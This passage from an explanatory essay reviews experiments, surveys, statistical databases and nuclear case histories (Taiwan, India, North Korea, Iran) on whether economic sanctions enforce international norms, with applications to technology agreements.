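Grimalda and colleagues chose Germany and Russia because earlier experiments had found that punishment increases cooperation among Germans but not among Russians. Similarly, in their single-country groups, the option to punish clearly raised contributions among Germans, while the gain among Russians was smaller and not statistically significant. Russians in these groups spent less than Germans on punishing low contributors and more on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as the group's median member. Punishment of the latter is a laboratory version of q, the chance of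 being punished despite keeping the norm.

Mixed groups of Germans and Russians did better than all-Russian groups and about as well as all-German ones. Without punishment, mixed groups had a 65 percent chance of avoiding the loss, about the same as all-German groups. With punishment, Russians in mixed groups at first contributed less than the Germans but caught up within a few rounds, and ended up contributing 20 percent more than Russians in all-Russian groups. Germans in mixed groups contributed no less than those in all-German groups, and the two nationalities no longer differed significantly in whom they punished.

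Only half of the mixed groups knew that the other city was in the other country. Contributions hardly differed between the groups that knew and those that didn't, but each token of punishment had a bigger effect on players who didn't know they were dealing with foreigners. Governments always know who is sanctioning them, so the weaker effect is the relevant one for real sanctions.

### Pledges backed by reputation or fines

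Many international agreements carry no penalty for violations beyond embarrassment. The Paris climate agreement asks governments to pledge their own emissions cuts and lets the others review them, an arrangement called pledge and review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this arrangement with 195 students in groups of five.

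Each player had 5 poker chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth a euro each. If a group of five put 50 chips or fewer into the pot, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero when the group gave all 100. The players chose a group target, announced how much each of them would give, and then gave in two stages. In some groups they also graded each other on the German school scale, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end.

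The grading led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had much less effect on what they gave. Contributions rose most when the grades came at the end, by 19 percent, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. Even that difference was of borderline statistical significance. Players who pledged little gave little, but of those who pledged a lot, some gave a lot and others almost nothing. Barrett said in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that countries deciding whether to cut their emissions want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", and that the game showed the Paris agreement does not provide it.

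An obvious remedy is to fine those who break their pledges. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) compared pledges with and without automatic fines among 371 participants from the National University of Singapore. In groups of three, each player chose how much to produce. Production earned money but also raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out that round's income. Self-interested players would each produce 25.8 units and face a 60 percent risk. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, which would lower the risk to 33 percent and raise expected income by about a quarter.

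After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Each player proposed a limit on their own production, the group voted on the set of pledges, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, members who exceeded their pledge paid 8 units of game money for every unit over it. In others, players awarded each other reputation points, and whoever collected the most had a real tree planted in their name.

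The agreements did not reduce production, with or without fines and reputation points. Average production was 23.5 units in the groups with no agreement and between 23.2 and 24.0 in the rest. Most players joined, and fines raised compliance among them from 90 to 98 percent. But the pledges were weak. Without fines or reputation points, only a third of the pledges were below what the player had produced in the opening rounds. That share fell to 19 percent with fines and 13 percent with both. Players who lost reputation points did not cut production afterwards.

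The fines failed because a player could escape them by promising little or by not joining. In the card game with the multilateral rule, the agreement fixed what members had to contribute, and those who stayed out still faced the tariffs. In earlier experiments reviewed by Del Ponte and colleagues, fines or forfeited deposits raised contributions when they were large enough to make free riding unprofitable and the agreement bound everybody. Smaller fines had mixed results. A single commitment for the whole group worked better than letting players choose their own. For technology norms, this is an argument for common rules with penalties that also apply to outsiders, and against letting each state write the limits that others will enforce.

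### From students to governments

Experimenters can change one rule while holding everything else the same, whereas nobody can rerun the grain embargo with a binding treaty. The comparisons between rules are therefore the most useful results. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, and there is no evidence that governments would coordinate at the same rate of 15 cases out of 19.

Some features of the games make cooperation easier than it is between states. After every round, players saw what each of the others had done, which ruled out the disputes over evidence that delay real sanctions. They knew the exact payoffs and had to answer test questions about them before starting. In the card game, the same five people played all 25 rounds together, whereas a new government can drop its predecessor's embargo.

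Other features make cooperation harder. Students in the card game could not talk to each other as diplomats constantly do, and free discussion is one of the few things that reliably improves cooperation in such games. All five players were also equally powerful, so no large state could take the lead and pay others to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg note that unequal countries would have different gains from trade and a different tipping point. Their players also could not choose between resisting a tariff and putting up with it, because retaliation was built into the payoffs.

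The stakes were also small. A student who earned 500 tokens in the card game left with €20, and no jobs, export industries or elections were at risk. Grimalda and colleagues accept that results from individuals may not scale up to states, but they argue that the games still show how willing ordinary people are to abide by an agreement, and that any international agreement needs this willingness. In their sample, people who cooperated more were also slightly more likely to save water, recycle and buy environmentally friendly goods.

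### What voters will pay for

Democratic governments that impose sanctions need voters to put up with the costs. Survey experiments test whether they will by giving randomly chosen groups of people different information, or different sanctions to judge, and comparing their answers.

Paul Musgrave asked Americans about sanctions at various costs, in surveys that included one in 2026. Support fell substantially as the expected cost rose, and increased substantially when the sanctions seemed likely to succeed. People also gave fewer moral reasons for sanctions as the cost rose. In a separate experiment about a crisis over Taiwan, respondents were unwilling to bear economic burdens of any kind to sanction China. Support that depends on success is fragile, because if the target holds out for the first year, the sanctions look futile and support for continuing them weakens.

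*Conditional Humanitarianism* reports a July 2022 survey of 2,007 people in Germany, which had depended on Russian fuel. Respondents used a slider to show how much more they would pay for energy each month to support various packages of sanctions on Russia, though the payments were hypothetical. The average answer was just over €30, about a tenth of a typical respondent's energy bill. Seizing Russian oligarchs' assets added €4.74. Higher unemployment among ordinary Russians made a package more attractive if it also hit the oligarchs and less attractive if it spared them, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

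The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a survey in which 66 percent of respondents would punish firms that refused to leave Russia if punishing them carried no personal cost. Respondents' willingness depended strongly on that cost.

Governments can make the case for bearing the economic costs of sanctions. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, ran experiments on seven real disputes, three of them about sanctions on Russia. In Sweden, Finland and Hungary, with about 3,000 respondents in each, some people read that sanctions had raised energy prices and brought a recession closer. Others read that lifting sanctions early might encourage more aggression by Russia or other countries. Across the seven disputes, information about costs made people more willing to compromise, while warnings about future violations made them less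 willing. When people read both, the warnings tended to have the stronger effect. Many voters seem to accept this argument for deterrence.

Warnings about the next breach persuade only voters who believe that the target did something wrong. More than 90 percent of Swedes and Finns held Russia mainly or entirely responsible for the situation in Ukraine, but only 40 percent of Hungarians did. A secret technology program would probably leave voters more room to doubt that a breach took place than an invasion does.

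Support also depends on which norm the target broke and who the target is. *Human rights violations and public support for sanctions* reports that people think torture deserves punishment more than violations of politically contested rights, such as reproductive rights, do. In an experiment with 1,502 Americans, *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025) found strong support for economic sanctions and cuts in military aid against uncooperative allies. In Germany and the Netherlands, *Punishment Among Allies* found that support for sanctions within the European Union depends heavily on whether people expect them to work and whether their own country is the target.

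Researchers have asked much less about technology. In a University of Maryland survey, 74 percent of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. That was down from 81 percent in 2024, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. People who favor an enforcement agency may still be unwilling to accept higher prices to punish a violator, and Musgrave's respondents were reluctant to do so when the violator was China.

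## Statistical studies of how often sanctions work

Voters are more willing to support sanctions they expect to succeed. Published estimates of how often sanctions work range from under 5 percent to over half. Before doing any statistical analysis, researchers choose which episodes to include and what counts as a success, and these choices explain most of the difference.

### The first large count

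The best-known list of threatened or imposed sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a book by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, first published in 1985. It covers episodes since 1914. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. Pleasing voters at home did not count towards either score. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, so both had to be at least 3. If a target gave in completely (4) but the sanctions played only a minor part (2), the product was 8 and the episode counted as a failure.

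In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) put the 1990 edition's success rate at around a quarter, while Iacoviello puts the 2007 edition's at about a third. The raw counts are closer to a third. The 1990 edition classed 40 of its 115 cases as successes, or 35 percent, and an updated table published by Cato Unbound lists 76 successes in 224 cases up to 2014, or 34 percent.

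| What the sender wanted | Successes, 1914–1969 | Successes, 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 7 of 11 (64%) | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Regime change or democracy | 7 of 17 (41%) | 22 of 73 (30%) |
| An end to a military adventure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 |
| Weaker armed forces | 3 of 9 (33%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Another major change of policy | 2 of 16 (13%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All cases | 23 of 63 (37%) | 53 of 161 (33%) |

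Senders that made modest demands succeeded more often. Several of the other rows contain so few cases that judging two or three of them differently would change the results, but the failure of all ten sanctions efforts against military adventures since 1970 is hard to attribute to chance.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted 5 of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition, or 4 percent of its 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more convincing reason for giving way. Of the other 35 cases, he judged that 18 had been settled by direct or indirect force. He found no evidence that the target had conceded in 8, classed 6 as ordinary trade disputes, and considered 3 unclear.

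Elliott replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure, so sanctions can have helped even in cases where force also played a part. The two sides disagreed partly because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer's team asked whether they contribute. A government thinking of breaking a technology norm faces whatever mix of pressure the sanctioning states choose, so the team's looser standard is probably more relevant to its decision. That standard also depends more on the judgement of whoever scores the cases.

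A success rate of one in three is not obviously poor. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that senders usually design sanctions to cost themselves little, so even a 30 percent chance of success can be worthwhile. One in three is also no worse than the rates Pauly reports for American threats of all kinds.

### Threats and the newer databases

Hufbauer's list consists mostly of sanctions that governments imposed, so it tends to leave out successes in which the target gave in to the threat alone. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data to include these cases.

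*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. Each case has a single target, so a government that threatens three countries at once creates three cases. In their analysis, a case is a success if the target gave in wholly or partly, or if the two sides negotiated a settlement. A threat succeeds only if this happens before any sanctions begin.

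According to Felbermayr and colleagues, targets changed their policies in over half of the cases when threats were included. For imposed sanctions alone, the rate in the TIES data was again around a quarter. The comparison with Hufbauer's list is inexact because a negotiated settlement can include concessions by the sender. TIES also contains many trade disputes, which Pape excluded, and a target can give up an import quota more easily than a weapon.

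TIES also helped researchers sort out widespread contradictions in the literature. For example, some studies found that sanctions succeed more often against allies, some found less often, and others found no difference. Bapat and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on which other variables each researcher included. They took 18 factors from earlier work and ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to success while holding the others in the model constant, for every possible combination, or 262,143 models in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target robustly predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

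The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Database, which incorporates the earlier lists and contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It classifies them by the sender's announced objective, in nine categories, and by outcome: total success, partial success, negotiated settlement or failure. The compilers rely on public documents and the senders' official announcements. A government that has grown tired of a sanction has a motive to announce that it worked, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution with declarations that end sanctions after many years.

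The most common objective is the defense of human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 percent of them ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure, and the other 40 percent are still in place. Iacoviello quotes the success rate as 40 percent. Leaving out the unfinished cases raises it to about two thirds. Both figures are correct, but the lower one seems the safer guide, because a sanction that has gone on for twenty years without result looks more like a failure than like missing data.

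Sanctions meant to destabilize a regime mostly failed. Among the objectives unrelated to security, sanctions meant to change a specific policy failed most often. This is discouraging for technology norms, because a demand to stop building something would presumably count as a demand for policy change. The database has no separate category for breaches of arms or technology agreements. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than sanctions meant to end one. This is consistent with Schelling's argument that deterring an action is easier than compelling one, although some of the wars counted as prevented might never have started anyway.

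Sanctions that governments imposed in the 2010s and have since lifted lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with about 9 years for those from the 1960s and more than 13 for those from the 1950s. Part of this decline is an artefact, because a sanction from 2015 that had ended by 2023 can't have lasted longer than eight years, and recent sanctions that will run for decades are not yet in the average. Some sanctions do last that long, as 5.4 percent of those begun in the 1950s are still in force.

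Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender gives up. Caetano and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Felbermayr and colleagues, used the same database to separate these outcomes. Targets were more likely to comply with financial and military sanctions than with trade sanctions. Senders were more likely to give up on trade and travel sanctions, and on sanctions over human rights. Targets complied more often when they were more democratic, more equal or politically volatile, which describes few of the governments that run secret weapons programmes.

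### What a success rate leaves out

Cuba is the best-known sanctions case because the sanctions against it have gone on for decades without achieving their aim. Political scientists who judged by cases like it once wrongly concluded that sanctions don't work. Researchers later corrected this mistake by building databases that include short and obscure episodes. These databases can't include states that behaved because they expected to be punished, so a selection effect remains.

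Two invented worlds show how much this matters. In world A, 100 states are tempted to break a norm. The threat of sanctions deters 70, the other 30 break it, and sanctions then make 6 of them reverse course. In world B, only 30 states are tempted. The threat deters none of them, all 30 break the norm, and sanctions make 6 reverse course.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| States tempted | 100 | 30 |
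| States deterred | 70 | 0 |
| States that break the norm | 30 | 30 |
| States that reverse under sanctions | 6 | 6 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 20% | 20% |
| Tempted states that end up keeping the norm | 76% | 20% |

A complete record of every sanction ever imposed would show 30 breaches and 6 reversals both in world A, where the threat of sanctions is the main reason states follow the norm, and in world B, where the threat has no effect until after a breach. The 20 percent reversal rate is therefore not evidence for or against deterrence.

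A more convincing threat can lower the measured success rate of sanctions. Suppose that in world A such a threat also deters 5 of the 6 states that would have given in under sanctions. The threat now deters 75 states, 25 break the norm, and sanctions reverse 1 of them. The success rate drops from 20 percent to 4 percent because the states most sensitive to sanctions are no longer in the sample.

A low success rate does not prove that sanctions deter states, because the rate could be low whether or not they do. An advocate who explains every failure by pointing to unseen violations that were deterred is making a claim that nobody can check. Evidence of deterrence has to come from somewhere other than the list of sanctions.

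The Global Sanctions Database contains indirect evidence that threats of sanctions may have become less effective. Since the 1990s, a sender has been more likely to sanction a target the larger its economy is relative to the target's, and this effect has grown over time. Before the 1970s the relationship was slightly negative. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that large countries used to get their way with small ones by threatening sanctions, so only disputes between countries of similar size led to sanctions. As trade opened up, small countries could find other partners, threats became less effective, and large senders had to carry them out. If so, sanctions have become more common partly because threats deter less. They also think that unspoken threats may work better than spoken ones, because any government that considers testing a nuclear weapon already knows what to expect.

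### Nuclear programmes and dependence on the United States

To detect deterrence, a researcher also has to study states that did not break the norm, and identify why the threat of sanctions would have affected some states more than others. The political scientist Nicholas Miller did this for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

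Miller's study uses a change in American law. In the mid-1970s Congress passed legislation that committed the United States to sanction states that took certain steps towards a bomb. After 1976, governments had much less reason to hope that Washington would ignore such steps. The threat mattered more to states that depended on the United States. Miller measured dependence by a state's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. If the threat of sanctions deters, dependent states should have become less likely to start nuclear programmes once the threat was credible, while the likelihood should have stayed about the same for states with little to lose.

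Since the late 1970s, dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's 2014 dissertation, attributes most of the worldwide decline in new programmes to this deterrent effect. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Those later programmes were started by insulated governments outside the American sphere of influence.

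Sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (14 percent) against programmes already under way. Non-proliferation would rank among the worst uses of sanctions on that figure alone, but it may be one of the best once deterrence is counted.

Imposed sanctions can still work when the target has misjudged them, and Miller describes two such cases. A government may have thought sanctions unlikely, as South Korea and Taiwan could when they started their programmes before the American laws. Or it may have expected sanctions only from the United States and then faced a broad coalition, which is how Miller explains the concessions by Iraq and, for a time, Iran. A coalition that states expect should therefore deter more of them than one that comes as a surprise, but reverse fewer programmes, because the states it could have moved never start one.

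*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) contains four scholars' reviews of *Stopping the Bomb*, the book that grew out of this research, and Miller's reply. Much of the argument was about what else changed in the 1970s.

Matthew Fuhrmann raised the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, as another possible influence. A statistical marker for "after 1976" could pick up the treaty's effect as well as that of the American laws, and a second marker for "after 1970" would overlap with it so heavily that the two effects would be hard to separate. Miller's model accounts for whether each state had ratified the treaty, and both ratification and dependence reduced the odds of seeking a bomb. Miller added that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed and the sanctions laws did not. This is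 decent evidence that the treaty was not enough on its own, but the laws may still have worked only because the treaty had already made clear what counted as a violation.

Julia Macdonald suggested that states may have stopped trying because they could no longer buy the equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, was founded in the same years to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller's reply, the most persuasive part of the exchange, is that a shortage of equipment should have affected every country, since the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group. Yet no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have.

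Macdonald's other objection is harder to answer. The book infers what governments thought about the threat largely from what they did, but a government might believe a threat and defy it for domestic reasons, or comply for reasons unrelated to sanctions. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside the target governments would have helped, and blamed a shortage of declassified documents and the language barrier. Without that evidence, the study shows that the expected states held back when expected, but their motive remains an inference.

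Jayita Sarkar doubted that the threat of sanctions was as firm as Miller's argument requires. The Carter administration waived the rules to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme once it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Sarkar also argued that the United States was in economic decline in the 1970s and too dependent on its allies to hurt them. Miller acknowledged the exceptions but argued that policy had still changed a great deal, since before 1964 Washington rarely threatened proliferators and even considered helping France. The exceptions should have weakened deterrence, so if dependent states held back anyway, a consistently enforced threat might have a larger effect than the one Miller measured.

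Andrew Coe thought Miller's book neglected the Soviet Union's role. In work with Jane Vaynman, Coe argues that the superpowers colluded, because if the United States let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same, and both would lose influence over them. On this account, the norm held because each superpower disciplined its own side. Miller disputes whether it was the French bomb or the Chinese one that persuaded the United States to change its position. Coe also objected that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, since a state that gives up a reward loses something too. Miller replied that his book never denied this.

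American protection can't easily explain a change in the late 1970s. It may reduce the need for nuclear weapons in states that host American troops, but many of those states were already protected before 1976.

The whole effect depends on one dominant sender and on a threat that survived changes of government. Bell et al. (2023) credit the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments believable over the long term. Macdonald notes that if the United States pulls back, the burden will shift to groups of states, which have difficulty acting together.

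### One sender or many

Studies disagree on whether joint sanctions work better than those of a single state, though policymakers tend to assume they do. Drezner counted at least four studies in which the most successful sanctions had the least cooperation among senders, and in 2000 he could find no statistical test with a significant result in the other direction. Those studies used Hufbauer's data. When Bapat and Morgan later repeated the comparison with the TIES data in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, joint sanctions succeeded more often, a result they called somewhat surprising.

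The selection effect may account for some of the reversal. If threats from large coalitions make more targets give way at once, those coalitions impose sanctions only on the targets that hold out, and a list of imposed sanctions will understate how well joint action works. Bapat and colleagues make this argument about threats that come through international institutions. TIES includes the targets that gave way early, while Hufbauer's list mostly leaves them out.

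In Hufbauer's list, sanctions the United States imposed alone succeeded less often after 1969, while those it imposed with partners succeeded about as often as before. The updated table gives results for all American sanctions and for those imposed alone, and I subtracted the second from the first to get the cases with partners. Between 1914 and 1969, the United States succeeded in 10 of 19 cases alone (53 percent) and 7 of 17 with partners (41 percent). Between 1970 and 2014, it succeeded in 11 of 54 alone (20 percent) and 25 of 57 with partners (44 percent). The early numbers are small, and Washington probably found partners more easily in some kinds of dispute than in others. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if targets used to have few alternatives to the American market and later had many.

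The number of senders may matter less than whether an international institution is involved. In the 262,143 regressions, the involvement of an institution was one of the two robust factors, while having several senders was not. That fits Drezner's argument about backsliding. But institutions also choose their cases. Because of the veto, the UN Security Council mostly acts against targets without a powerful backer, which might have given in to almost any sender.

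There is much less doubt that joint sanctions do more economic damage. Felbermayr and colleagues treat this as one of the firmer findings in the literature. Iacoviello's December 2025 review describes a model by Ghironi and colleagues (2025) in which coordinated sanctions cause large losses because the target can't shift its trade to a third country. In the model, the exchange rate also depends on the kind of sanctions, so a falling currency doesn't prove that sanctions are hurting the target, though commentators often treat it as proof. Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025) show that limits on a country's exports push its currency down, while limits on its imports push it up, so a target's currency may recover because the country can't buy goods abroad.

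Third countries make the damage from sanctions harder to measure. Kwon and colleagues (2024), whose work Felbermayr and colleagues review, found that ignoring the effects of sanctions on trade with third countries distorts estimates of the direct impact on trade by more than 50 percent. The distortion can go in either direction, because some third countries avoid the target for fear of the sender, while others trade more with it, as China, India and Turkey did with Russia after 2022. Cuba lost more from third countries staying away than from the direct loss of American trade. Targets also adapt at home. Sanctions on Iran, for example, raised its output in some branches of farming by up to 30 percent. Felbermayr and colleagues think that overestimated costs may explain why many studies fail to find that costlier sanctions succeed more often.

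### Which violators face sanctions at all

Success rates count only cases in which sanctions were threatened or imposed, which leaves out many violations. In *Punishing the Violators?* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Erickson examined arms embargoes and economic sanctions as ways of enforcing international norms and found that states punish violators unevenly.

According to the Global Sanctions Database, 17 countries, including North Korea, Somalia and Libya, were under sanctions from nearly all other countries in 2023, while 48 countries faced none. Large states sanction small ones more than the reverse. Democracies are 5 percentage points more likely than autocracies to impose sanctions and 17 points less likely to be targets, a gap that has emerged only since the 1990s. Some of this must reflect conduct, since autocracies presumably break more of the norms that democracies care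 about. But conduct doesn't explain the American waivers for India and Pakistan. Both had plainly committed violations, and the United States waived sanctions because it had more urgent interests in its relations with them.

A government that studies this record will look at what happened to states that were as useful to the senders as it is, rather than at the average success rate. The sanctions in the first section's example deterred gains of up to 2.4 units. If a state expects an even chance of a waiver, they deter gains of only up to 1.2.

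## Case histories of nuclear weapons programmes

Taiwan, India, North Korea and Iran all faced penalties over nuclear weapons work. They differed in how much they depended on the governments that punished them and in what those governments offered in return for restraint.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government began working towards a bomb after China tested its first one in October 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used to make plutonium for its first test, and started it up in 1973. Taiwan also needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel. It tried to buy one in West Germany until the United States objected, and its scientists then started building a small one. Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit its declared sites.

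Few governments have depended as heavily on a single sanctioning state as Taiwan did on the United States. Taiwan had lost its UN seat to Beijing in 1971, and many countries, including Canada, had broken off relations. The United States armed it, was bound by treaty to defend it until the end of 1979, and sold it power reactors and fuel. By the mid-1980s the United States bought nearly half of Taiwan's exports, and American-designed reactors generated about half of its electricity.

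In 1976, after press reports of secret reprocessing, the American ambassador warned Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, that nuclear cooperation was at risk. Chiang promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. American experts who visited a few months later found suspicious work continuing, and in 1977 Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle the reprocessing equipment, end the related research and shut down the reactor for checks. Taiwan agreed, and the reactor later restarted.

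In the 1980s the work resumed in secret, and by 1987 Taiwan was building a new facility to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. The Reagan administration then insisted that Taiwan close the research reactor permanently, which it did within months.

Taiwan is probably the clearest success for a threat of sanctions against a programme already under way. Washington made most of its threats in private, so Taiwan's leaders could give in without a public defeat, and it asked for something specific, the closure of named equipment. But Taiwan's leaders broke their first promise. The threat made them stop without making them want a bomb any less, and the second settlement probably lasted because it took away the reactor. Their fear of losing reactor fuel also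 can't be separated from their fear of losing American protection. Washington got its way in 1988 even though the defence treaty had ended eight years earlier, but Taiwan still relied on it for weapons.

### India

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The test broke India's assurances to its suppliers and a norm that most other states had accepted, but it did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had never joined.

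Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. The United States did much less and kept sending fuel to an Indian power station for several years. The heaviest penalty built up slowly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of the reaction to the test. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity because it couldn't get enough uranium.

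India tested five more devices in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests before the end of the month. American law left President Clinton little choice but to impose sanctions. The United States ended most aid, stopped arms sales and export credits, barred its banks from lending to the Indian government and opposed World Bank loans. Japan, India's largest aid donor, froze new loans, and Germany, Canada and several others cut aid. Britain, France and Russia refused to join them. The Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

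The sanctions imposed on India after its 1998 nuclear tests did little economic damage. The United States took about a fifth of India's exports, but the sanctions did not restrict ordinary trade. India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy grew by more than 6 percent that year. Within two months, the US Congress exempted food credits at the urging of wheat farmers who feared losing sales to Pakistan, and it then let the president waive most of the other measures. President Bush lifted nearly all that remained in September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and wanted closer ties with India. India had announced a halt to testing immediately after the 1998 explosions, but it had not met Washington's demands that it sign the test-ban treaty and stop making plutonium for weapons.

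In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule on inspections. The Bush administration had lobbied hard for the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last day. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its pledge not to test, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

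A government might reasonably conclude from India's case that a large country can outlast sanctions if the states imposing them want its friendship for other reasons. South Koreans who favor a national bomb have made a similar argument, expecting Washington to tire of punishing an ally. The comparison is weak in one respect, because South Korea exports a far larger share of its output than India did in 1998 and imports all its reactor fuel. India also waited 34 years for its exemption. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, although China kept selling it reactors. There is no good evidence that the exemption led any country to start a programme. North Korea's and Iran's were already decades old by 2008, though Iranian officials have cited India's treatment to accuse the West of double standards. The exemption more clearly weakened the threat of sanctions, because it showed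 that the suppliers' rule was negotiable.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council adopted nine major rounds of sanctions over the same period, all unanimously. The early rounds covered arms, luxury goods and named companies. Those of 2016 and 2017 banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and required other states to send North Korean workers home. The country's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $300 million in 2018.

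North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and outside estimates in 2025 gave it around 50 warheads. One reason the sanctions did not stop it is that the governments most alarmed by the programme had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off. More than 90 percent of its trade was with China, whose leaders disliked the bomb but feared the collapse of a neighbouring state more. They would vote for sanctions that hurt North Korea, but not for any that might bring down its government.

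The sanctions also came late. When the Council finally cut off most exports, North Korea had already tested four or five nuclear devices, and in 2017 it tested missiles with the range to reach the United States. By then the sanctioning states were asking it to give up an existing arsenal. The sanctions did give North Korea a reason to bargain. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the most damaging UN sanctions. President Trump wanted other sites included, and the summit ended without a deal.

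North Korean officials have repeatedly cited Libya as another reason to doubt such offers. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in exchange for an end to its isolation, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, died in 2011 in an uprising that NATO aircraft supported.

From 2022 Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and North Korea had large stocks. Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had monitored the sanctions since 2009, after failing to get an expiry date added to the sanctions. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted to keep the panel. The panel, which had recently been investigating Russian arms deals with North Korea, stopped work at the end of April. The sanctions remained legally in force, but Russia could veto any attempt to tighten them while it traded arms with North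 Korea.

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, found that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024, and that Russia had sent back more refined oil than the UN cap allowed. No veto can end the team's work, and its members have good intelligence services. But the UN panel had eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, and UN members had a duty to cooperate with it. The new team includes only sanctioning states and their allies. Its findings may be just as accurate, but an undecided government can dismiss them more easily.

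### Iran's sanctions and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same machines, called centrifuges, can produce both. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

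The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions. Russia and China voted for all four after weakening them. The sanctions covered nuclear and missile equipment, arms, and named companies and banks, but not oil.

The United States and the European Union did much more damage in 2011 and 2012, when they targeted payments for Iran's oil. The United States had bought almost nothing from Iran for years, but the Asian and European refineries that bought Iran's oil relied on American banks, so Washington could use secondary sanctions to deter them from buying it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its economy shrank by more than 6 percent in a year. In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani won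 the presidency after promising to get the sanctions eased.

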